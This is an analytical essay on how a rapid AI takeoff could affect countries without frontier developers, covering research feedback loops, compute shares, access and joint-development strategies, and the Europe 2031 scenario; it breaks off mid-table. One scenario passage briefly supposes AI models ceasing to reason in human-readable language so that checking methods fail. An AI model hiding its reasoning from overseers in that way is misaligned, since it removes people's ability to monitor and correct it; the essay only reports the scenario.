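# Rapid AI takeoff and the countries that do not build frontier AI

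## What a rapid AI takeoff is and who stands outside it

A rapid AI takeoff is a transition, over months or a few years rather than decades, from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far more capable AI. It would start with AI systems doing most AI research. Better systems would do that research faster, and so produce still better ones. Many people who take the idea seriously think the process could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many others expect it to stall early or never begin.

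Nearly all the companies that could set off a takeoff are American or Chinese. These companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable AI systems (frontier AI). Countries without one, in practice all but the United States and China, would live through a takeoff that happens abroad. They would depend on foreign models and face whatever damage those models did, and their governments might have very little time to act. How badly placed they are depends first on how a takeoff would work.

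### How AI research could speed itself up

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That is too certain, because research gets harder as people find the easy ideas first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. Machines that do research would face the same difficulty, so automating research is not enough for a takeoff. Each gain in capability must also speed up progress by more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

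*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses that condition mathematically. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) to train a model of a given ability. One simple measure of efficiency is the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

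Two feedback loops act on efficiency. One runs from efficiency straight back to itself, since what researchers have already found makes the next improvement harder or easier to find. The other, the "core feedback loop", runs through AI: better algorithms make more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Progress then accelerates on its own if

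ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is the capability of the models. For instance, ε(Ȧ,C) is the effect of more capable models on that rate of improvement.

At the threshold of 1, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the yearly improvement, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the yearly improvement less than doubles, growth slows and the process fizzles out. If it more than doubles, growth speeds up, even without extra researchers or chips.

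In an invented example, the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 percent, so the core loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, and progress fades unless the company hires people or buys chips. If the models become more useful to researchers, so that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.4 percent, the core loop adds 0.7. The total is then 1.1, and the company's progress accelerates in a self-sustaining way.

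Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the real figure using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI systems. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to reach the threshold. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. That is well below the threshold, but the comparison is uncertain. The 9 percent figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

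AI progress could also cross the threshold and later fall back below it. If AI agents write good code but lack a good researcher's judgment, the pace of research would still depend on humans. Experiments need chips, so a shortage would limit how many ideas even a more capable model could test. High-quality data may also run short. In each case, one scarce input limits what the others can contribute, and gains in capability do less to speed up discovery. A takeoff could therefore last only a year or two and end when the chips run out, though outside countries would still have to live with the results.

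AI might also become excellent at improving AI while improving much less at the broad range of work an economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat these as separate quantities. A purely narrow acceleration would matter little to a factory owner in Poland or a ministry in Kenya, at least at first, while a broad one would change the competition and threats that those countries' workers, exporters and armed forces face.

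### How long it takes, and what grows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The rapid takeoff that worries policy writers is mostly what Bostrom would call moderate. A slow takeoff would give countries time to import the technology, train people, pass laws and found competing firms, as they did with earlier technologies. In a fast takeoff, governments would have to rely on what they had already prepared. In a takeoff lasting months or a few years, they could still act, but only if they moved far faster than they usually do.

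The formula above holds compute fixed, so it describes an acceleration in software alone, which could run on chips already in data centres. Cunningham and colleagues add a wider loop in which AI raises economic output and the proceeds pay for more chips and more data. This wider loop can move only as fast as people can build chip factories, connect power and install machines.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) traces a takeoff from AI research to technology at large and then to industry. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year worldwide, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human one, combined research effort would surge, enough to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would advance fastest, while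 particle physics and drug development would be slowed by lengthy or expensive experiments. However, research effort does not turn into discoveries at a fixed rate, and the bottlenecks in the economists' model apply here as well.

Outside countries would have more bargaining power in an industrial expansion than in a software takeoff. A software takeoff could happen in a few buildings in the United States without needing anything new from abroad. An industrial expansion needs lithography machines, memory chips, metals, robots and electricity, many of which other countries sell.

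### Who has the compute, the people and the money

The usual figures come from *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article by two people who work on technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. According to the article, the United States and China control 90 percent of the world's computing power, employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers, and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined.

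Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, splits the compute figure between the two countries, reporting that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* also says the two countries host around 90 percent of supercomputing capacity. The three figures match, but this may be due more to a shared estimate than to three separate counts, and developers have built a great deal since May 2025. The order of magnitude is probably right, though the exact split between the United States and China is less certain.

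On those numbers, the United States has five times as much AI compute as China, so it is odd to treat the two as equals. But China's models perform better than its compute would suggest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) cites independent evaluations that place the leading Chinese systems months behind the strongest closed American ones.

Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). By lag alone, China and Europe look closer than most writers suggest. They differ mainly in scale. China has about three times Europe's compute, based on a comparison of Segal's figure with that of Negele and colleagues, and in 2024 it produced fifteen notable models to Europe's three. A lag in months is also a poor guide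 to what would happen in a takeoff, because accelerating progress could make AI advance far more in six months than it does now.

Counts of models vary by source. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, which, added to China's 15, makes 55. The European Council on Foreign Relations counts 73 "cutting-edge" models from the two countries that year and 13 from the rest of the world. Other countries' share is small on both counts, and about 15 percent on the second.

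The rest of the world has its largest share in talent, with 30 percent of the top researchers. This share is also the easiest to lose, because researchers, unlike data centres, can move abroad for work. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, but the United States attracts the most talented ones.

Most AI funding is private. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, Segal reports, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A country that does not build frontier AI therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies as well as the governments that oversee them.

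The United Kingdom shows how far a capable state can be from the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country with deep research strength, old and respected cyber security institutions, and no frontier laboratory. The government has committed £2 billion to multiply public compute twentyfold by 2030, and public AI capacity grew about tenfold within a year of its January 2025 plan. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer at the centre of that effort, draws roughly 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, or about 125 to 175 megawatts, and the leading laboratories are building campuses measured in gigawatts. Britain's investment lets it run models on its own soil, test other people's models and train national ones, which is useful but not enough to compete at the frontier.

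### Three groups of outside countries

Middle powers are countries that do not build frontier AI but have a rich or large economy and a capable state. Winter-Levy and Leicht name France, India and the United Kingdom, which lack the scale, capital, energy and compute to build frontier AI alone. There is no agreed list. The Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* suggests that perhaps ten or fifteen G20 members easily qualify, including Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey. It also counts Brazil and India, though some people there would rather see their country as a rising great power. Some middle powers have their own AI companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but Winter-Levy and Leicht judge that these remain less capable than the American and Chinese leaders and see no sign that the gap is narrowing.

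A few countries hold a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. The clearest case is the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Every advanced chip factory needs these machines and ASML's continuing help with them. Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside them, and Japan supplies specialised materials and equipment. Japan and South Korea are middle powers too, but unlike Britain and Canada, they make products that American developers would miss within months.

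Another group is the low- and middle-income countries that have neither a chokepoint nor the means of a middle power. They make up most of the world's states and get the least attention from people who write about takeoff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* separates middle powers from the least developed nations because middle powers have functioning economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform. Segal doubts that even middle powers can realistically control their own AI, and is more doubtful about developing economies. Income alone does not determine which group a country is in. India is poor per head, but its size and state capacity make it a middle power. Malaysia has drawn investment in AI infrastructure from both the United States and China. Ethiopia or Bangladesh would have much less bargaining power.

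All three groups are exposed to the dangers of AI. Criminals can use AI to attack a hospital in any country, whether or not its government can buy the best defensive tools, and Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that defence is considerably harder without access to frontier systems. A country that stayed out of AI altogether would give up the benefits and still face most of the dangers.

### Four worlds for a middle power

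*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), an October essay for Carnegie, argues that a middle power needs to know both how fast AI will progress and how large the "frontier premium" will be. The frontier premium is the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheaper alternatives. Those alternatives include open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four possible worlds.

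In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of compute bring large gains, and one company or a small group pulls ahead. The leaders keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training cheap copies on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap to China widens. The US government has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems, as it briefly did in June 2026. A middle power's best protection may be a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

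The names of the other three worlds suggest where they belong. Transform or Die presumably combines fast progress with a small premium. Nearly everyone can get strong AI, and the danger for a country is reorganising its economy more slowly than its competitors do. Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large premium, where the best systems stay scarce and their owners have time to sort customers into tiers. Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress with a small premium. In that world AI would be most like an ordinary technology, and the rewards would go to the countries that use it well.

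A rapid takeoff rules out the two slow worlds, at least while it lasts, so the open question is how large the premium is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that speed and premium are not independent. If progress comes from using more and more compute, the spending that makes it fast may also put the leading country too far ahead for others to catch up. That makes Chokepoint World more likely, given a takeoff, than a grid of four equal boxes would suggest.

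The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers, also has a fast-or-gradual axis, but its other axis is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. This distinction is useful alongside Carnegie's because, when the premium is large, a middle power that falls out with one seller can still turn to another if there are three rivals, but has no alternative if there is only one.

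### Four views and five questions

People fall into roughly four camps on what outside countries should do. On the access view, these countries lose power by default and should use what leverage they have to secure access to frontier AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht make that case in Foreign Affairs. On the joint-development view, middle powers should build frontier AI together. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes cooperation with a more modest aim, to preserve some technological choice for countries that cannot match the United States or China on their own.

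The prevention view is that outside countries should act to stop or slow the development of superintelligence. To support this, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so a country that is behind at that point stays behind. The Foundation for American Innovation holds the adoption view, that using AI well matters more than building or owning the best model. On this view, middle powers were never going to win the race, which frees them to do other things.

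The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Could governments respond in time? A four-year building programme is no use in a two-year takeoff, and a treaty might take longer than either.
2. Would the leader's advantage grow or shrink? The prevention view needs it to grow. The adoption view is much more comfortable if followers can keep close behind.
3. Would access to the best models be withdrawn? If it would not, a shared frontier developer is a very expensive insurance policy.
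4. Would other countries' leverage last? The access view depends on it, and so does any plan to make Washington and Beijing slow down.
5. Would the economic gains reach other countries? They might go to whoever uses AI well, or stay with the companies that own the models and the governments that tax them.

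## The case that outsiders lose power unless they secure access

The access view begins with a bleak account of what happens to a country that does nothing. Leicht gives the fullest version in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He assumes that AI progress will continue and may speed up, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that economic and military power will go to whoever can use the best AI. He then asks what follows for the 193 countries without a frontier developer. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject his conclusion, but a rapid takeoff could easily make all of them true.

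### How a country ends up on the periphery

Many people in San Francisco worry that AI will create a permanent underclass of workers whose labour nobody needs. Leicht thinks Americans have better protection from this than almost anyone else. They can press their government to tax AI companies or slow automation, and it has the power to do both. AI profits also enlarge the American tax base, and the revenue could pay for benefits and retraining. Voters in the Philippines have no such influence over a company in California. If AI takes over the work of Philippine call centres, the Philippine government loses tax revenue just when more people need help, and it will struggle to tax the foreign developer that gained the business.

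AI can harm a country's economy even if nobody there uses it. A manufacturer loses export orders, for example, when a rival abroad uses AI to cut its costs. The benefits are harder to get, because local firms must be able to buy good AI and know how to use it, and developers will design their products for the customers they serve first. Making AI safe would not solve this problem, because the more Americans benefit from AI, the further other countries could fall behind.

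Leicht sees three reasons why developers and the US government might restrict sales. Rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing capacity to serve everyone. Favouring trusted customers, most of them American, helps with all three. In spring 2026 a few American firms had about two months' head start with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. They reportedly used the time to strengthen their defences. If later models are as good at product research as Mythos is at hacking, a firm that always gets access two months early could use each head start to extend its lead over competitors.

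Lacking access to the best AI matters only if the second-best is much less useful. That is clearly true for some work. A bank's defences have to beat whatever model the attacker has, and a trading firm has to beat other trading firms, so no fixed level of quality is good enough. Much other work has no opponent. A hospital that uses AI to schedule appointments loses little if a hospital in Boston has a better scheduler. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for defence, finance and exports, and much weaker for the rest of the economy.

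He also concedes that people outside the frontier countries may live well. They would keep their factories and skilled workers, get some of the new technology, and could see their incomes go on rising at the pace of the past two centuries. They would become poorer only relative to Americans. Leicht replies that anyone who finds this acceptable has failed to imagine how extraordinary life at the frontier could be. This is not very persuasive, since a Portuguese family whose income had doubled might not mind that American incomes had gone up tenfold. He argues more persuasively that a country so far behind in industry and arms could not refuse a stronger one's demands. He compares it to an 18th-century society that sat out the Industrial Revolution and thought this wise until steamships defeated its navy.

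### Why protection could make the decline worse

Leicht thinks a middle power would most likely end up on the periphery by building a domestic substitute for foreign AI and shielding it from competition. A government might start by requiring public offices to buy domestic AI, then push private firms to do the same by putting up barriers against American products. If the domestic AI is worse, the firms that rely on it will have higher costs than their foreign competitors, much as expensive energy has priced some countries' industries out of world markets. The government then has to protect those firms as well. Each round of protection makes the economy less competitive and reopening it more painful. The country also ends up with little to trade with the United States, which has no use for an inferior copy of its own AI industry.

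Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and then entered world markets successfully. Leicht answers that they were growing faster than the rest of the world, so the gap shrank while their industries were protected. An ageing European country that protected its industries while the frontier accelerated would fall further behind. This argument is strong, and it holds even if protection never spreads beyond AI. The spiral is more speculative. A rule about what software ministries buy is much less restrictive than a closed economy, and a government that saw its exporters suffering could stop.

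Leicht thinks poorer countries are less likely to make this mistake because most of them have few strategic assets to waste and less attachment to past greatness. But they also have less to offer in the kind of deal he recommends. Countries would supply the sites and electricity for data centres that American developers are short of, along with money and political tolerance, and receive access to the AI that runs there. The United States would find it hard to back out because it would lose computing capacity that its companies had already paid for. A country that hosts American military bases or sells vital exports might get an agreement without building anything, but a poor country with an unreliable grid and no bases has nothing comparable to sell.

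Leicht argues that access alone would not be enough. He also wants countries to adopt the Danish labour market model, called flexicurity, in which firms can dismiss workers easily while the state retrains those workers and pays them generous temporary benefits. And he wants countries to specialise in things that stay scarce when intelligence is abundant, such as German and Japanese manufacturing skill. He acknowledges that his plan would bring high fees, deep technological dependence and a degree of political submission.

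### Three ways to keep access

AI is unusually easy to withhold. A country can stockpile oil or weapons in case of an embargo, but every query to a frontier model needs a working data centre and a willing provider. Even a foreign model run in a local data centre soon falls behind without updates, and the chips eventually need replacing. Winter-Levy and Leicht see three realistic strategies for a middle power in this position.

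One option for these countries is to ally closely with the United States or China, a strategy called bandwagoning. Britain appears to be doing this with the United States through regulatory cooperation and infrastructure deals. But the ally may change its mind once the country depends on it. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain because of an unrelated dispute over food safety standards. A full cut-off would be far worse, because companies could lose services overnight and might need months or years to find replacements.

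Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia come closest to hedging, or playing the United States and China against each other. This gives them cheap access as long as markets stay open and American and Chinese systems work together, but they could lose that access if the world splits into blocs. Leicht raised the same worry in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), warning that the two powers may leave other countries little room to choose their own course.

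The remaining strategy is sovereignty, in which a country builds enough computing capacity to develop frontier AI itself. France says it is pursuing this strategy, but its plans fall short in energy, compute and talent. An underfunded attempt could leave a country stuck in an unprofitable second tier, and even a successful one might not be profitable if the profits go to other parts of the supply chain.

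Winter-Levy and Leicht advise governments to watch the technology closely, stay able to switch, and avoid any path that would rule out importing frontier AI. This advice is sensible for a slow transition but much harder to follow in a rapid takeoff, because a switch that takes a year could use up most of the time available.

They also recommend owning something the great powers cannot do without, preferably an asset that customers need continuously. ASML's machines need constant servicing, so the Netherlands still has something to withhold after the machines are sold. India's large stores of data from professional services could be valuable to AI developers, but India would lose that bargaining power once it sold the data. The American government already makes some deals of this kind through its Pax Silica initiative, which offers allies access to American technology in exchange for contributions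 to the chip supply chain.

### Davidson's plan for bargaining with Washington

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes in more detail how a country might bargain. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States could eventually produce about 99 percent of world output. But he is unsure whether the United States or China would win, so he thinks Washington needs allies. In his view, Britain, the European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should help it on condition that their companies can buy frontier AI on the same terms as American ones and their armed forces get comparable access.

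Access might be enough to keep these countries economically relevant, because AI produces most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. Suppose AI adds $100 to the value of a German machine. The manufacturer keeps $80 if competition between developers holds the price of the AI at $20, but only $10 if one developer has no serious rival and can charge $90. Davidson's hope therefore depends on competition between AI companies as well as on access.

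In the first stage of his plan, Davidson lists ways to deter a cut-off, starting with data centres. A middle power would host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access. He thinks the companies would welcome this, because capacity abroad gives them more leverage against their own government. The US government had threatened Anthropic when the company refused to allow the use of its models for legal mass surveillance.

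Wide adoption is meant to provide leverage in a similar way, since a developer loses more revenue when it cuts off a bigger customer. But the customer also loses more, and the developer may lose little when chips are scarce, which is also when rationing is likely. Daan Juijn of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, argues in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that when compute is very short, American companies have little reason to keep serving Europe because they can sell all their capacity elsewhere.

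Davidson also suggests that governments buy shares in AI companies once these list on the stock market, investing billions or even trillions of dollars in exchange for guarantees of access. Shares would at least give a country part of the profits, though a company cannot keep a promise to its shareholders if the US government forbids it. Countries could also offer diplomatic and military support for American foreign policy, which would give the US government a reason to keep its allies strong.

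Davidson's most contentious proposal concerns China. A country with no alternative can only ask for access, so he wants middle powers to build a relationship with Beijing and be willing to sell it chips and chip-making equipment if Washington shuts them out. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. Few countries could also make the threat believable. Taiwan makes the chips, but it can hardly supply them to a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. The Netherlands could redirect chip-making machines to China but would face American retaliation, and Britain has much less to redirect. Poorer countries can buy Chinese AI more freely, but Washington would lose only a customer. The plan also requires a country to be a loyal ally and a plausible defector at once, and preparing to defect would make its loyalty less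 convincing.

Davidson proposes further measures for once governments fully understand what is at stake. The allies might demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its commitments, and he says they should keep their nuclear deterrents and build up industries such as robotics and batteries. If all this failed, a second stage would aim to have superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. He does not recommend that middle powers build frontier AI because he thinks they would struggle to catch up.

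He says this is only the best plan he could think of, and he is unsure that strong middle powers would be good for the world. With them, democracy would not fail everywhere if it failed in America, and they might press both great powers to slow down. But having more states with power could also lead to more wars and more racing, and alerting governments to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

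### Europe 2031

The best-known version of the access view is Europe 2031, a story that seven researchers, policy specialists and investors published with the writer Tom Chivers on 11 June 2026. It follows Caroline, a European Commission official, through five years of decline. She wants a fallback in case Europe's AI companies fail to catch up, but her superiors politely ignore her. Leicht's advice heavily shaped the plot, so the story illustrates his argument but does not independently support it.

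In the Europe 2031 scenario, a fictional Chinese company called Zimo publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos in 2027, after several European governments have begun to require domestic AI for important public work. Criminals use the model to lock universities, hospitals and regional governments out of their computers and demand ransoms. Public bodies that bought only European AI suffer most, because the fictional European champion, Helios, is far behind the American leader in cyber defence. Those with American contracts do better, even though the best American models reach Europe two to six months late. The attacks subside after the United States and China both restrict open-weight releases of frontier models, but these restrictions leave Europe more dependent on closed American models.

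In 2028 Washington tells the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling and servicing its older lithography machines in China. The Dutch ask for help, but several EU members fear American retaliation, and Japan and South Korea do not get involved. Washington then threatens to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Dutch give in and get nothing in return. The same year, AI models stop reasoning in language that people can read, so many of the methods for checking them no longer work. The EU's AI Office, already in disputes with two American developers, does not act.

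In the scenario Europe 2031, the American economy is growing by 3.8 percent a year by August 2028 and the European one by 1.6 percent, even though Europeans can still use largely the same models. The scenario attributes the difference to American ownership of the AI companies, slower adoption in Europe, and European firms that cannot reorganise quickly. This is a problem for a simple version of the access view, because Europe falls behind well before anyone rations its access.

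In 2029, compute is so scarce that the United States rations it by sorting countries into tiers. Most of Europe is in the second tier, and its allocation from American cloud companies is halved. The EU considers using its strongest trade weapon, the anti-coercion instrument, which lets it restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on it, but the vote falls short of the required majority.

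In one scenario, the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and toolmakers in 2030, partly for their industrial data, and turns car plants into robot factories. Unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and French debt grows out of control. China offers loans across the continent. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, the last thing Europe has that the great powers need. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline in isolation.

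### What is extrapolation and what is invention

Europe 2031's *About* (2026) says that the storyline is not a prediction and that the exact dates are not the point. The part closest to a forecast is the growth of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide at the beginning of 2026 and projects roughly 370 gigawatts by 2031. It assumes that annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because ASML cannot make its most advanced machines fast enough. For Europe, it counts existing and announced data centres, which total about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. Companies may never build some of the announced centres, and others may not have announced their plans yet.

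In these numbers, Europe's share of world compute starts at about 5 percent, reaches 8 percent in 2028 and ends slightly above 5 percent, so Europe does not lose ground in relative terms. The American share falls from around 80 percent to just under 70 as China and the rest of the world build more. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) puts the absolute gap at about 16 gigawatts at the start of the story and over 200 at the end. But Europe's ruin in the story results more from what governments do than from any fall in its share of compute.

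Some of the actions in the scenario would extend existing policy. Washington used the Foreign Direct Product Rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Pressure over the older machines would go one step further. The rationing also looks less far-fetched than it did. Schaefer notes that two days after publication the US government demanded that Anthropic block foreigners from its latest model, which the scenario had placed in 2029. That order is evidence that Washington is willing to restrict access, but it has no bearing on whether Europe's trade vote would fail or an American company would buy its carmakers.

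Those events are invented, as are the Zimo release and the ultimatum over ASML. The double ban on open-weight models matters most, because without it European organisations could run free models not far behind the best ones. Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calls the ban a plot device. Open-weight models are central to China's efforts to spread its technology abroad, so Beijing would give up its most effective competitive tool, and nobody can recall weights that are already public. Her objection is convincing against a formal ban, but Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from open releases. If enough of them did, Europe would lose access to these free models even without a ban.

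### How critics received it

The scenario spread quickly among people who work on European AI policy, and some critics objected to its fictional form. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* argues that writers of such fiction choose a frightening ending and work backwards, and that readers treat the result as a forecast whatever the author tells them. Sarah Weiler, in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026), accepts that policy advice always involves value judgements and guesses, but thinks the scenario's should have been argued for openly instead of hidden in a captivating story. The published compute forecast partly answers her, but nothing comparable supports the political steps.

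Other critics objected to the treatment of Europe. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Schaefer that the portrait of ignorant officials was unfair, because Commission staff understand the technology well even if they are not engineers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that successes such as the EU's code of practice for large AI models had been left out. For safety reasons, he also opposed copying the American approach of huge data centres and autonomous models. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe called public investment alongside American companies misguided, and would instead put the money into areas where Europe is already strong, such as lithography and specialised models.

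The proposed remedy, for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, would be very expensive. Kaltheuner calculates that it would require 55 gigawatts, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran continuously, more than Germany consumed in 2024. She agrees that the problem is urgent, but objects that the paper describes in detail what happens if Europe ignores a rapid takeoff without addressing what happens if Europe spends the money and the takeoff never comes.

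American cloud companies would gain from such a programme, so it is reasonable to ask who paid for the scenario. Europe 2031 (2026) states that its authors took no money from the AI industry and worked mostly in their free time. The Arq Foundation, which employs two of them, gave limited funding for things like the website and translation. Arq began as a programme of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), and CFG's *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* describes Arq as financially independent of CFG. The authors' statement does not name Arq's donors.

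The authors' jobs may matter more than the website budget. Judith Dada is a partner at a venture capital fund, and Michiel Bakker is a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells both frontier AI and cloud computing. The authors disclose these jobs and say everyone took part in a personal capacity. Readers have good reason to examine the recommendations closely, but none of this is evidence that a company influenced them.

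Kaltheuner's most serious objection is to the idea that Europe could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. In the scenario that proposes this exchange, the 2029 rationing is a routine American decision during a shortage, and she argues that no legal guarantee could prevent it. Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil. The harm to American companies would depend on how many data centres they had there. They could probably absorb the loss of 5 percent of the world's compute, but 15 percent would be a serious blow. Europe would also be switching off the machines that its own hospitals and companies relied on, so the threat would be most believable after Washington had already cut them off.

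## The case for building a shared frontier developer

A country that owned part of a frontier developer could keep its AI running without threatening anyone's power supply. Supporters of joint development, like supporters of the access view, worry about depending on foreign suppliers, and they conclude that only ownership offers lasting protection. No middle power could easily afford a frontier developer alone, but a group of them might.

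Sharing a frontier model makes economic sense because training it costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Several countries could split the cost of training, and each could then run its own copy at home under its own laws. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are already working on ways to train one model across several sites while each country keeps its data.

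### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that middle powers could reach the frontier by pooling compute, researchers and data. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

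Abecassis and colleagues count compute in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 of these, China had 231,000 and the United States had 1,079,000. The other G7 countries therefore had about 7 percent as much compute as the United States, and the blueprint depends mostly on machines that nobody has built yet. Its largest item is five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That date now looks unlikely. WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* shows that the EU was still inviting bids in July 2026, by then for seven sites. A large data centre takes at least a year and a half to build. Most of the chips would also have to come from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

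Their best-known finding is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. They took the 100 from the people listed under machine learning on Google Scholar. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California counts, and so does an American who teaches in Toronto. The figure shows how many people a project could try to recruit, but far fewer would come. Winter-Levy and Leicht's estimate that 30 percent of top researchers work outside the two countries is closer to what a coalition has now. Citation counts also favour established academics, while much of the knowledge a new developer needs is held by engineers whose employers keep their methods secret.

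The partnership would spread its data centres among its members but keep research at a few core sites, because a frontier team needs many strong people in one place. Countries would contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive rights to use the models, either equally or in proportion to what they put in. Governments would supervise the project, but appointed leaders would run it, since earlier joint ventures have lost time waiting for consensus. The researchers would bet on methods that need less scale. They would also try to make their models unusually reliable, which a hospital or bank might value more than a slightly higher test score.

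Abecassis and colleagues admit that reaching the frontier once would not be enough. They think existing and planned compute could probably produce a frontier model in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. A developer needs many such runs, including failed ones, for each generation of models. Abecassis and colleagues describe their method of extrapolating from past trends as unreliable, and they quote one forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

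The European Council on Foreign Relations proposed a looser arrangement in February 2026. The EU would start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's AI methods and share computing time, so that Canadians could use a European gigafactory and Europeans could use Canadian machines. The club would leave regulation until later because Japan and India are more interested in innovation than in regulation.

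Poorer countries could also benefit from this proposal. The club would sell them an alternative to American and Chinese AI and help them adopt it, and they could use its offer to negotiate better terms with those countries' developers. They would still be customers, with no say in how the club ran its models. But a developer with many owners might be less likely to cut them off, since the owners would have to agree to do it.

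### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht (2026) thinks a serious attempt would have to be far larger. *The Moonshot* puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht says his numbers may be well off but should have the right order of magnitude. He wrote the essay in June, just after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then the leading model.

| Item | Cost over four years |
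|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
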